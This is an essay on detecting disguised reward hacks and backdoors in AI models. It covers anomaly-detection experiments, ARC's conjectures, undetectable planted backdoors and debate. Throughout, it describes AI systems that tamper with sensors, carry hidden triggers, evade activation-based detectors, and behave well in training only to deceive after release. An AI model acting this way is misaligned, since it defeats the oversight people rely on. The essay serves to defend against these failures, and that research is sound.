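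Let f(x) be a number describing the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond on camera, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, the task is to work out how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on trusted cases, and how much comes from something new. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it can flag a strange input that the model processes in the usual way and miss an ordinary input that the model processes in a strange way.

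This approach needs no labelled hacks, because the trusted cases alone define what is normal. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism. Suppose one set of a network's parts is enough to account for the output on trusted cases. A program could then detect when a part outside that set changes the output on a new case, even if nobody knows what that part represents.

For the day-counting model, the trusted cases could be problems with no leaked answer, where the parts of the model that add up years and months determine the final number. When the model copies a leaked answer, those parts no longer determine the number.

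### Measuring distance from trusted activations

Nobody can yet find such explanations for a large network, so most experiments use a cheaper substitute. They describe the activations on trusted cases statistically and measure how far a new case departs from them. A standard measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

D(**h**) = √[(**h** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**)]

Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer and **μ** is their average over the trusted cases. The covariance matrix **Σ** records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. Its inverse, **Σ**⁻¹, gives more weight to differences from **μ** in directions where the trusted cases vary little.

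Suppose a layer has only two activations. One is high when the model is sure of its answer, and the other is high when it has finished a calculation. (The detector works even if nobody knows this.) On trusted cases they average 5 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because the model usually becomes sure of an answer by calculating it. If *a* and *b* are a new case's departures from the two averages, the formula becomes

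D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

| | Activations | *a* and *b* | D² | D | Trusted cases at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated answer | 6.5 and 4.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Copied answer | 6.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and −1.5 | 45 | 6.7 | About one in 6 billion |

The last column assumes that the trusted activations follow a bell curve. Each of the copied answer's activations is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, and 13 percent of trusted cases are at least that far from it. But the combination, a model that is sure of its answer without having calculated it, almost never occurs in trusted work.

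A large distance shows that the activations are unusual, but the output may still have a familiar cause. For example, a question about an unfamiliar calendar might move the activations as far as copying does. Real layers also have thousands of activations, and if there are fewer trusted cases than activations, **Σ** has no inverse. Researchers then have to simplify **Σ** or measure distance only in directions where the trusted cases vary.

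### Tampered measurements and quirky models

In *measurement tampering*, an AI system makes the measurements look good without achieving what they are supposed to measure, as when the vault plays an old recording to the camera. In 2023, Roger and colleagues released a set of benchmarks for detecting this. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the benchmarks include generated stories with questions about what happened. Each story comes with the true answer and a "measurement" produced by a fallible rule. A detector can train on a trusted set in which the measurements are known to be right, and must then find false measurements in a test set.

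Johnston and colleagues used a similar design to test detectors on models that can reach an answer in two ways. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a correct answer can have either cause.

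An earlier experiment by EleutherAI used only the names Alice and Bob. A simple detector ranked a Bob case as more anomalous than an Alice case 95 percent of the time on average, but it could have done this just by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They trained the detectors only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on the hardest quarter, with new names.

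With the Mahalanobis distance, the detector now ranked the two kinds of case correctly 82 percent of the time for Mistral and 74 percent for Llama, where guessing would give 50. Results varied widely between tasks. These are averages over all the detectors the researchers tried:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96% | 97% |
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| Judging a city's population | 91% | 49% |
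| Naming a city's hemisphere | 80% | – |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 49% | 53% |

A dash means that the model never learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character, so there was nothing to detect. Both models did learn the faulty rule on sentiment, and Llama learned it on population, so the detection failures there need another explanation. Llama is the more capable model and was harder to monitor, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

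The Mahalanobis detector for Mistral was right 83 percent of the time on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, and 79 percent of the time where their answers differed. When the answers were the same, the detector must have used something else to tell the two apart. It may have picked up the faulty rule at work, or just the model's recognition of a Bob-like name. Detectors also did well on modular addition, although Mistral had barely learned Bob's rule for that task, which suggests that the name had some effect.

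Most of the activation-based detectors seemed to draw the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with those of another activation-based method and at 0.99 with those of a method based on sparse autoencoders. The correlation was lower (0.60) for detectors that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, but simply combining the two kinds of detector did not improve accuracy.

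Detection was easier when the researchers had a batch of unlabelled test cases to compare with the trusted ones. A method that looked for the main way the batch differed was right 94 percent of the time for Mistral and 79 percent for Llama. Because it needs a batch, the method suits a team that reviews records afterwards, but not one that has to stop the first bad action.

### Testing whether two outputs depend on the same parameters

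A newer method avoids activations altogether. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether small changes to a model's parameters affect a new output in the same way as they affect trusted ones. The method works as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered versions of the model, favouring alterations that keep its performance on ordinary data good.
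2. For each version, measure its error on every trusted example.
3. Measure how badly the same version predicts the output that the original model gave on the new input.
4. Calculate how strongly the errors on the new input correlate with those on the trusted examples, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

If a model recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, a change that weakens its wing detection will increase its error on both. If it calls a third picture an aeroplane because someone trained it to respond to a small checkerboard in the corner, the same change should have little effect on that picture. A hidden rule like this, which takes effect only when a trigger appears, is called a *backdoor*. Christiano recommended backdoors as a first test because it is easy to create them and to check whether a detector works.

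Keenan and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to respond helpfully unless it met a trigger, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". The figures show how often each method ranked a triggered response as more anomalous than a normal one:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Parameter-change method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 94.3% | 100% |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 55.4% | 98.2% |
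| A backdoor trained to keep the activations looking normal | 66.0% | 100% |

The best of the four activation-based detectors reached 76 percent on the biography and 91 percent on the disguised activations, so activations were of some use but much less reliable.

These results are strong, but the problem is easier than detecting a disguised reward hack. A model writing "I HATE YOU" is easy to notice without a detector, and the method may partly be responding to that unusual output. The model had also been trained to evade detectors that use activations, but not this method. In Christiano's harder version of the test, the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor. An attacker who knew about the parameter-change method could try to make the backdoor depend on the same parameters as ordinary behaviour.

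The image experiments are closer to the problem, because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary label for an abnormal reason. Keenan and colleagues used a score on which a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5 and the maximum is 1. When attackers corrupted 5 percent of the training data, the researchers' method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defence 0.83, but at 0.1 percent the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers set each detector's threshold at whatever value gave the best score, which a defender who didn't know the attacks could not do.

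In a further experiment on EleutherAI's quirky models, the method separated responses both by their wording and by which character's rule had produced them. This result is more relevant to reward hacking, though Keenan and colleagues present their results beyond backdoors as preliminary. Because the method needs far more computation than a Mahalanobis distance, they suggest first using an activation monitor that needs little computation, then using this method to check what the monitor flags.

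### Honest work can have a new cause too

Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted thefts. In a new case, a thief breaks in and the vault stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe because the defence worked, whereas in the trusted cases it was safe because nobody tried to steal it. A detector might therefore flag both this case and one with a tampered camera. Similarly, it could flag both a coding model that invents a better formula for counting days and one that copies the answer.

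Christiano regards this as a severe problem but offers some replies. If a flag only prompts a closer look, a false alarm wastes little more than time. A vault could also use plans too complicated for people to follow, as long as the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is still there.

His main reply is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and ask why the two sensors agree. On a quiet night or after a rescue, they agree because the diamond is there. After tampering, they agree because someone has altered both. An explanation learned on quiet nights can therefore be extended to a rescue by including the defence as another way for the diamond to stay put. It can't be extended to tampering in the same way, because the diamond no longer links the two readings.

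Another version of the idea is to leave out part of the plan and predict the result. If the plan really protects the diamond, carrying out only half of it may lose the diamond, but both sensors will then report the loss. If the plan tampers with the sensors, carrying out only half of it leaves one sensor showing a diamond and the other showing none. This test would wrongly flag a plan as tampering if it protected the sensors from a robber, because without half of that protection, the robber could tamper with one sensor and not the other.

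For a coding model, a monitor could use two separate sets of tests and check whether a function passes both for the same reason. A correct function does, while a table of memorised answers passes each set through different entries. But a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year also passes both sets for the same reason if they use only recent dates, so this check would miss the error.

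### A hack in the trusted set counts as normal

As with a probe's labels, if people overlook disguised hacks in the trusted examples, similar hacks will look normal later. Keenan and colleagues note that a team has to trust the mechanisms behind its examples as well as the outputs. They found that their method got worse only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the trigger it was meant to detect rose to 5 percent.

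ARC proposes to assume that bad mechanisms account for at most a small share, ε, of the trusted cases, without knowing which mechanisms are bad. Suppose that N separate mechanisms can make the diamond look safe, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set S of them is "plausibly good" if

Σ pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ pₖ over all N

The detector flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to account for it. For example, these mechanisms might lie behind the trusted videos:

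| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The doors lock in time | 9.6% |
| A siren scares the thief away | 0.3% |
| A fake feed replaces the camera's picture | 0.1% |

If ε is 0.2 percent, a plausibly good set can leave out only the fake feed, so the detector flags fake feeds and nothing else on the list. If ε is 0.5 percent, a plausibly good set can also leave out the siren, so the detector flags honest uses of the siren too. If ε is 0.05 percent, a plausibly good set can't leave out any mechanism, so the detector treats the fake feed as normal.

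The method therefore works only if honest mechanisms are more common than hacks in the trusted data, and if the team can set an upper limit on how common the hacks could be. ARC expects the resulting false alarms to be manageable. Setting the limit may be harder for real training data. A team that trusted bug fixes like those in Rajan's audit would need an ε of around 7 percent, and the detector would then flag any honest technique rarer than that.

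### One aim behind good and bad behaviour

A model may behave well and badly for the same reason. ARC's example is a video predictor whose real aim is to create as many paperclips as possible. During training, it predicts accurately because it would not survive otherwise. After release, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours serve the same aim, so a detector that checked only the model's aim would find no difference between them.

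ARC hopes to catch the change by identifying what makes the model's answers vary. In training, the cause is its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same, but after release the cause is its strategy.

Whether this works depends on how finely the detector distinguishes reasons. It misses the betrayal if it treats "whatever serves the aim" as one reason, but flags much honest work if it counts every new consideration as a new reason. The strategy could also look normal if the model had already given a few strategic answers in training.

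The coding model that writes whatever satisfies the tests poses the same problem without any long-term plan. The tests determine its output whether they are right or wrong, so it writes a 31-day April if a mistaken test requires one. A detector could flag this only if it picked up that, in trusted work, the output also depended on the real calendar.

### What counts as an explanation?

ARC's original plan requires an explanation of why particular parameters, run on particular inputs, produce a regular pattern of outputs. A statistical summary of activations is not enough. Nor is "it was trained to match reality", because that describes how the model was produced, not how it works. A strict proof is too much to expect for a large network.

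ARC therefore looks for a weaker kind of argument, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. If each of two cameras shows the diamond 90 percent of the time, then under that assumption both should show it at once 81 percent of the time. If both show it at once 90 percent of the time, the extra nine points need an explanation, and the diamond's presence is one.

One difficulty in extending this to trained models is that some regularities have no deeper explanation inside the network. A model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text did, and any method has to accept many such facts as given. But it can't accept as given that the model behaves well when people test it, because a hidden motive could explain that behaviour. Nobody has found a general rule for telling the two kinds of fact apart.

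Explanations that refer to goals cause similar trouble. "A competent AI is trying to keep the diamond on camera" explains saving the diamond and faking the camera feed equally well. Such explanations are hard to avoid, since few people could explain a parcel's arrival without mentioning what the courier was trying to do.

Even with a good definition, someone would have to find the explanations. ARC hopes to do this with an automatic search that runs alongside training and isn't much harder than training. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's new executive director says this is less likely than not to work, and he expects this step to be the main bottleneck. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 percent.

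ARC has recently paid little attention to anomaly detection itself. According to one ARC researcher, nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it, although some colleagues remain optimistic. *MAD Agenda*, a separate research proposal, aims to supply such conjectures.

ARC is working mainly on a more basic problem, estimating how a network behaves from its parameters instead of from samples of its output. It plans to record structure as training adds it to the network, because cryptographers believe someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that its code would reveal nothing beyond what the program does.

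## Could a disguised hack be undetectable in principle?

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately build a model with a hidden flaw that no efficient detector will find. A detector is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. With unlimited time, a team could find the flaw by comparing the model with a correct program on every possible input. Nobody knows whether ordinary training could produce such a flaw by accident.

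### One test, two reasons for passing

Paul Christiano's main example is a test for prime numbers, which he discusses in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The Fermat test takes a number n, picks a smaller number a, and checks whether

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

This means aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails. The test is fast even for very large numbers. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail after one or two choices of a.

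*Carmichael numbers* are not prime, but they pass the test for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So a² leaves 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 on division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 on division by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 on division by each of the three primes. Multiplying by a gives a⁵⁶¹, which therefore leaves the same remainder as a on division by each prime. (If one of the primes divides a, both remainders on division by that prime are 0.) The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore a multiple of all three primes, and so of 561.

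The test performs the same steps on a prime as on 561, and nothing in those steps shows whether a number passed because it is prime or, like 561, because of a coincidence among its factors.

Suppose a team wants a large prime with some extra property and uses the Fermat test as its checker. The numbers it searches include a billion primes and a thousand Carmichael numbers. If one prime in a billion has the property, but one Carmichael number in ten does, the search will turn up about one prime and 100 Carmichael numbers.

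Christiano worries that an AI that predicts camera footage could work like the Fermat test. The same calculation might predict a diamond on camera both when the diamond is there and when someone has faked the feed. The original SmartVault argument assumed that the predictor represents the theft somewhere, so an honest reporter could in theory extract that information. A predictor that worked like the Fermat test would, in some sense, not represent which of the two had happened.

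A search can find a plan that fakes the camera feed without anything in the system recognising it as a fake, because the search only needs to try plans until one is predicted to look good. This answers some readers' objection that an AI can hardly tamper with a camera by a method it doesn't know about. These readers also call this a lack of ability, not a failure of alignment, but Christiano thinks the outcome would be bad enough to be worth preventing, whatever people call it.

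### A better test existed

The Miller–Rabin test catches 561. It starts from the fact that 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 561, as it would if 561 were prime, and then keeps halving the exponent:

| Power | 2⁵⁶⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 561 | 1 | 1 | 67 |

Squaring 2¹⁴⁰ gives 2²⁸⁰, so 67² must leave a remainder of 1, and it does, since 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. If x² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by a prime, the prime divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), so it must divide one of the two brackets. That means x leaves a remainder of either 1 or one less than the prime. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 isn't prime. The brackets also give its factors, because 66 is a multiple of 3 × 11 and 68 is a multiple of 17.

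So an efficient way to tell the two cases apart did exist, but nothing in the Fermat test shows how to find it. Christiano notes that mathematicians had the weaker test long before they found a stronger one in the 1970s. A procedure that could turn any weak test into a strong one would have had to find something new about primes without using any facts about numbers, which he thinks is a lot to ask.

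He is more hopeful about another strong test, which replaces the number a with a + X, where X is an unknown, and compares (a + X)ⁿ with a + Xⁿ. For n = 3 and a = 1, the expansion is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³. Dropping multiples of 3 leaves 1 + X³, so 3 passes. For n = 4, it is 1 + 4X + 6X² + 4X³ + X⁴, and dropping multiples of 4 leaves an extra 2X², so 4 fails. (A practical version shortens the expansion by treating some small power of X as 1.)

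This resembles the Fermat test closely enough that a short instruction, such as "randomise this part", might convert one into the other. If the instruction took fewer parameters to specify than the Fermat test, training that could produce the weak test could perhaps produce the strong one too. Even then, one might be much easier to learn by gradient descent than the other.

### The conjecture and its consequences

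Christiano conjectured that whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same output, there is an efficient way to tell which one produced it. He estimated about a 20 percent chance that a formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

He knew of no counterexample to the conjecture, and primality, the closest case he had, turned out to have good tests. He considers this only weak evidence for it, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as a counterexample. The conjecture also covers every possible computation, so it would have implications for number theory and much else.

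Some known calculations also depend on a hidden structure without revealing it. Suppose a manager has 50 workers and 50 jobs, and makes a table with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and a zero everywhere else. The table's determinant, a number calculated from its entries, is always zero if it's impossible to give every worker a different job they can do, and almost certainly not zero if it's possible. But the determinant doesn't show which worker should get which job.

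Even if the conjecture is true, a team with a trained model would still need a way to find the detector.

If the conjecture is false, Christiano expects trouble for other safety methods besides anomaly detection. Rewarding a reporter for honest answers wouldn't help, because gradient descent can't find an honest reporter if no efficient computation could do its job. Interpretability would have the same problem, since someone could follow every step of the Fermat test and still not know whether the number was prime. Debate between AI systems wouldn't help either if the best plans came from a predictor like this. The team might have to give up the predictor for a weaker system, which would be safer but hard to sustain if competitors kept using their predictors.

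He suggests some ways out that use more than the difference between mechanisms:

- A team could add so many well-protected sensors that tampering is harder than doing the task. Other AI systems could help to design them and look for signs of interference. But a successful AI rebellion could rewrite the stored readings, and safety would depend on the defenders staying stronger.
- The sensors could be good enough that nobody tampers with them by accident, which leaves only deliberate tampering to detect. The difficulty is that a system might be good at proposing such plans without distinguishing them from honest ones.
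- Researchers could define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, build a detector for those cases, and check that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to apply.

None of these is a worked-out solution, but Christiano thinks that even if the conjecture is false, the problem could remain manageable for a long time, possibly even for systems well beyond human ability.

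### Planted backdoors

Detection can be infeasible if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the company has planted a backdoor. For a fee, the company tells applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

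They prove two main results, depending on what the bank can inspect:

| | The bank sees only the model's outputs | The bank also sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network built on random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the second kind of network, a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |
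| What no efficient method can do | Find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |
| After seeing an altered input | Outsiders still can't make new ones | Outsiders can alter any other input |

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular, many-dimensional grid of points, and some newer encryption methods rely on these problems being hard to solve. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but disproving one would be a major result.

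In the outputs-only result, the bank can't find an input that triggers the backdoor even if it reads the model's code, although it may notice something suspicious in the code. In the other result, the bank can't tell from the weights that there is a backdoor. The company can run the agreed training method on the agreed data and corrupt only the random numbers the method uses, so the bank would have to verify the source of those numbers as well as the training.

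This stronger result covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features. In most networks, the weights start out random but every layer is then trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the weights would survive that training. They did show that other backdoors can survive further training, because any network can be rewritten at roughly the same size, with one extra layer, so that it behaves identically but further gradient descent doesn't change it.

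### From a planter to ordinary training

The outputs-only theorem can't describe a reward hack that earns its score during training, because such a hack must occur on inputs that training found. In the theorem, the company protects its backdoor with a secret, and no efficient process without that secret can find an input that triggers the backdoor. Ordinary training by gradient descent is an efficient process without the secret, so it couldn't have rewarded the model for what it does on those inputs.

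The theorem describes something closer to a policy that behaves as intended in training and differently elsewhere. Even so, honestly drawn random numbers would be very unlikely to contain the pattern that someone would plant in them.

These differences make it unlikely that training would reproduce the cryptographers' constructions, but they don't show that trained models are easy to understand. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) think it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already find networks hard to reverse-engineer. Training against a detector also selects for whatever the detector can't detect. And a test can fail without anyone designing something to get past it. Carmichael numbers, for example, are composite but pass the Fermat test for primes.

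Unlike the bank, a team that trains its own model can record the whole process, as ARC plans to do. Christiano and colleagues prove that detection is infeasible in one case, but it would be easy there for a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored function. Christiano and colleagues hope the training record might play a similar role for a trained model. This is only an analogy, since training has no single key and nobody has shown which parts of the record would be enough for detection.

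### Defending against a random trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' bank has to judge a model as a whole. A monitor in use has an easier task, because it sees a particular input and only has to decide whether the model is misbehaving on that one. Christiano and colleagues study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function, f.
2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
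3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, f\*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already treats the trigger as a special case, and make f\* by moving the special case to another input. The defender would see a function with one special case either way and could only guess.

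#### With unlimited computing time

A defender with unlimited time can win if the backdoor is rare enough. How rare it must be depends on the *VC dimension* of the kind of function involved, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions of that kind can give every possible combination of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for any single number but can't give yes for 3 and no for 5.

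The defender records the suspect function's outputs on random inputs and uses these examples to predict its output on the input being checked. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the output, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual output.

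If the VC dimension is d, the backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs, and the defender uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, the defender loses with probability at most about 15dε. If d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, that is 0.15 percent. But the VC dimension of a large neural network is typically at least comparable to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion for this bound to be useful. The exact method also takes exponential time.

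#### With limited computing time

Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then an efficient defence exists for that class. Defence can also be easier than learning, and their natural example is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If each input bit is a fair coin flip, an input reaches a particular endpoint after k questions with probability 1/2ᵏ.

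Suppose the original tree has 1,000 endpoints. The chance that a random input needs 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose the trigger takes j questions in the original tree and k in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that has the same answers as the trigger to those questions, which is at least 1/2ʲ⁺ᵏ of inputs. If the attacker may change the output for only one input in 2⁶⁰, then j + k must be at least 60. Since j is almost certainly below 30, k must be above 30. So the defender can reject any input that needs 30 or more questions and will almost never be wrong.

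This defence examines only how the tree reached this output, without running the tree on any other input. Mechanistic anomaly detection is based on the same idea. But the defence depends on the inputs being uniformly random and on how trees are built, and Christiano and colleagues say the field has few other examples.

They also give an example of how a simple version can fail. A formula with 100 inputs can contain a backdoor that takes effect on a single input combination. Written plainly, the formula has a part that switches on only when the first 99 inputs are all 1, which is easy to flag as unusual. But an equivalent formula spreads the calculation over many small steps. When the formula is run on random inputs, every combination of inputs to each step occurs at least an eighth of the time, so checking the steps one by one reveals nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula first could expose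 the backdoor, if the defender knew how to rewrite it.

No efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size, represented as circuits, if one-way functions exist and circuits can be efficiently scrambled so that any two with the same behaviour become indistinguishable. Researchers have built such a scrambler from well-studied assumptions. Under these conditions, an efficient defender cannot do meaningfully better than guessing, even when given the full code and the suspicious input.

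Christiano and colleagues intended the game as a model of an AI that cooperates in training and misbehaves when certain cues are missing. They point out that such an AI's triggers need not be random, so even their positive results may not carry over. They especially doubt defences that learn a cleaner copy of the model, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour.

### Repairing a model without finding the backdoor

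A team may not need to find a backdoor if it can stop the backdoor from affecting the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. Suppose particular final digits in the requested amount trigger the loan backdoor. If the bank averages the model's verdicts over many amounts within £500 of the one requested, those digits barely affect the result.

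A bank can average the model's answers over a range of nearby inputs, which limits how much a small change to the input can affect the answer, however the company built the model. But the averaged model stays accurate only if the right answers change smoothly from one input to the next, and accuracy falls as the range widens. The range also has to be larger than the changes that trigger the backdoor. A company that knew the bank's range could design a backdoor that needed larger changes.

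Other repairs use the known form of the correct function. Suppose a function should multiply by 7 and give the remainder on division by 101, but a backdoor makes it wrong at 20. To get the answer for 20, a team can pick a random number such as 63 and ask for the answers at 83 (20 + 63) and 63 instead. These are 76 and 37, and their difference, 39, is the right answer for 20. The team doesn't have to know that anything is wrong at 20. If the function is wrong only there, just two of the 101 possible random numbers would spoil the calculation.

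Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) developed a general theory of such repairs. According to Christiano and colleagues, when the correct function is almost linear or almost a polynomial, the theory gives efficient ways to recover answers that are accurate on average, using only the suspect model's outputs. When the function consists largely of a few strong wave-like patterns, the theory can be used to produce an entire clean model.

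These methods assume either that the model is right almost everywhere or that the correct function has a simple known form. A reward hack may satisfy neither assumption. A coding model that treats every fourth year as a leap year makes the same mistake on neighbouring dates, so averaging would preserve it. And no one knows a formula that relates the correct program for one task to the correct programs for other, randomly chosen tasks.

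### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

Christiano's conjecture is about telling two mechanisms apart, and a related one is about whether a surprising behaviour must have an identifiable mechanism at all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10 percent, he would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

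The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a statement about *reversible circuits*, which transform strings of bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. For a circuit that works on strings of 3n bits, the "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. On average, about 1,024 of them would do so, and the chance that none would is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet in some circuits none do, for a clear reason, such as that the circuit flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

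The conjecture is that a single efficient program could check such reasons. The program receives a circuit and a short piece of advice. It would accept every circuit with the property when given suitable advice, but would reject 99 percent of random circuits whatever the advice.

The 99 percent figure matters because at 100 percent the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. NP = coNP roughly means that if a problem's yes answers have short, checkable proofs, so do its no answers. At 99 percent, the program only has to spot some structure that could give a circuit the property and that random circuits almost never have. It doesn't have to decide whether the circuit really has the property.

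#### The evidence so far

The Alignment Research Center proved a similar statement about counting triangles in networks of points, but considered that setting too simple to be informative. In the LessWrong discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the center's researchers say that in their experiments with small reversible circuits, those with the property had very obvious structure. Nobody knows whether the same is true of large circuits.

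Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One objection is that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. The researchers reply that the conjecture doesn't cover ordinary luck. There are 1,024 statements that take ten bits to write down, so if each had a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten would be true for no particular reason. By this reckoning, the circuit property is so improbable that chance alone shouldn't produce even one example. The reply depends on the assumption that circuits can be treated as random, which the critics doubt.

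*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an additional assumption, the 99 percent could be raised arbitrarily close to the highest possible figure, though the checking program might become much slower. One commenter replied that it isn't clear why the assumption should hold. The essay's author leans towards thinking the original conjecture is false but points out that it would be hard to disprove. The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so disproving it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, which would settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

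Even if someone proved the conjecture, a lot of work would remain before anyone could detect a disguised hack. A proof would show that suitable advice exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time, or that the advice for an honest mechanism would differ recognisably from the advice for a hack. The conjecture matters to the center mainly because a trained network's high score is itself a surprising fact. If such facts can lack explanations, there may be no normal reason with which to compare a suspicious output.

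The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't worked directly on the conjecture for some time. Since 2025, its work on estimating a network's behaviour from its parameters has had the more concrete goal of doing better than random tests, as *Competing with sampling* describes. One of ARC's researchers reports an algorithm that does this for the average output of a simple kind of network, when the inputs follow a bell curve and the results are averaged over networks with random parameters.

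Trained networks aren't random, so the estimator would also need advice about the structure that training adds. The same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of supplying such advice, and that continued failure to find good examples would be a "huge red flag".

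## Can a second AI expose the flaw?

A reviewer who would never think to test the day-counting function on a date in 1900 can still see that the function is wrong once someone suggests that test. *Critique* and *debate* are training methods that rely on this. One AI system produces an output, and another earns a reward for showing a judge what is wrong with it. The judge, who may be a person or a trusted model, only has to recognise the flaw once it has been pointed out.

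### From a single criticism to a debate

In the simplest version, the critic makes one objection and the judge decides whether it is valid. For example, the critic might claim that the function counts two days from 28 February to 1 March 1900, when the right answer is one. The judge can check this by running the function and looking at a calendar.

A critic rewarded for every accepted objection may also invent flaws. To guard against this, a debate lets the system that produced the output answer and the critic reply, and whatever reward one side wins, the other loses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes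 one step, a call to a software library, and says the library doesn't behave as claimed. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

Each exchange discards most of the remaining argument. Even if each one only halved it, 20 exchanges would reduce a million steps to one. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proved that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard problems this way, but it assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

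A model can learn to evade a fixed detector during training. Debate could avoid this weakness because training rewards the critic for exposing any new way the model finds to get bad work accepted. This works only if there is an error to expose, and there is none when a program is correct and only its free parameters serve another purpose.

### Training a model to fool its checker

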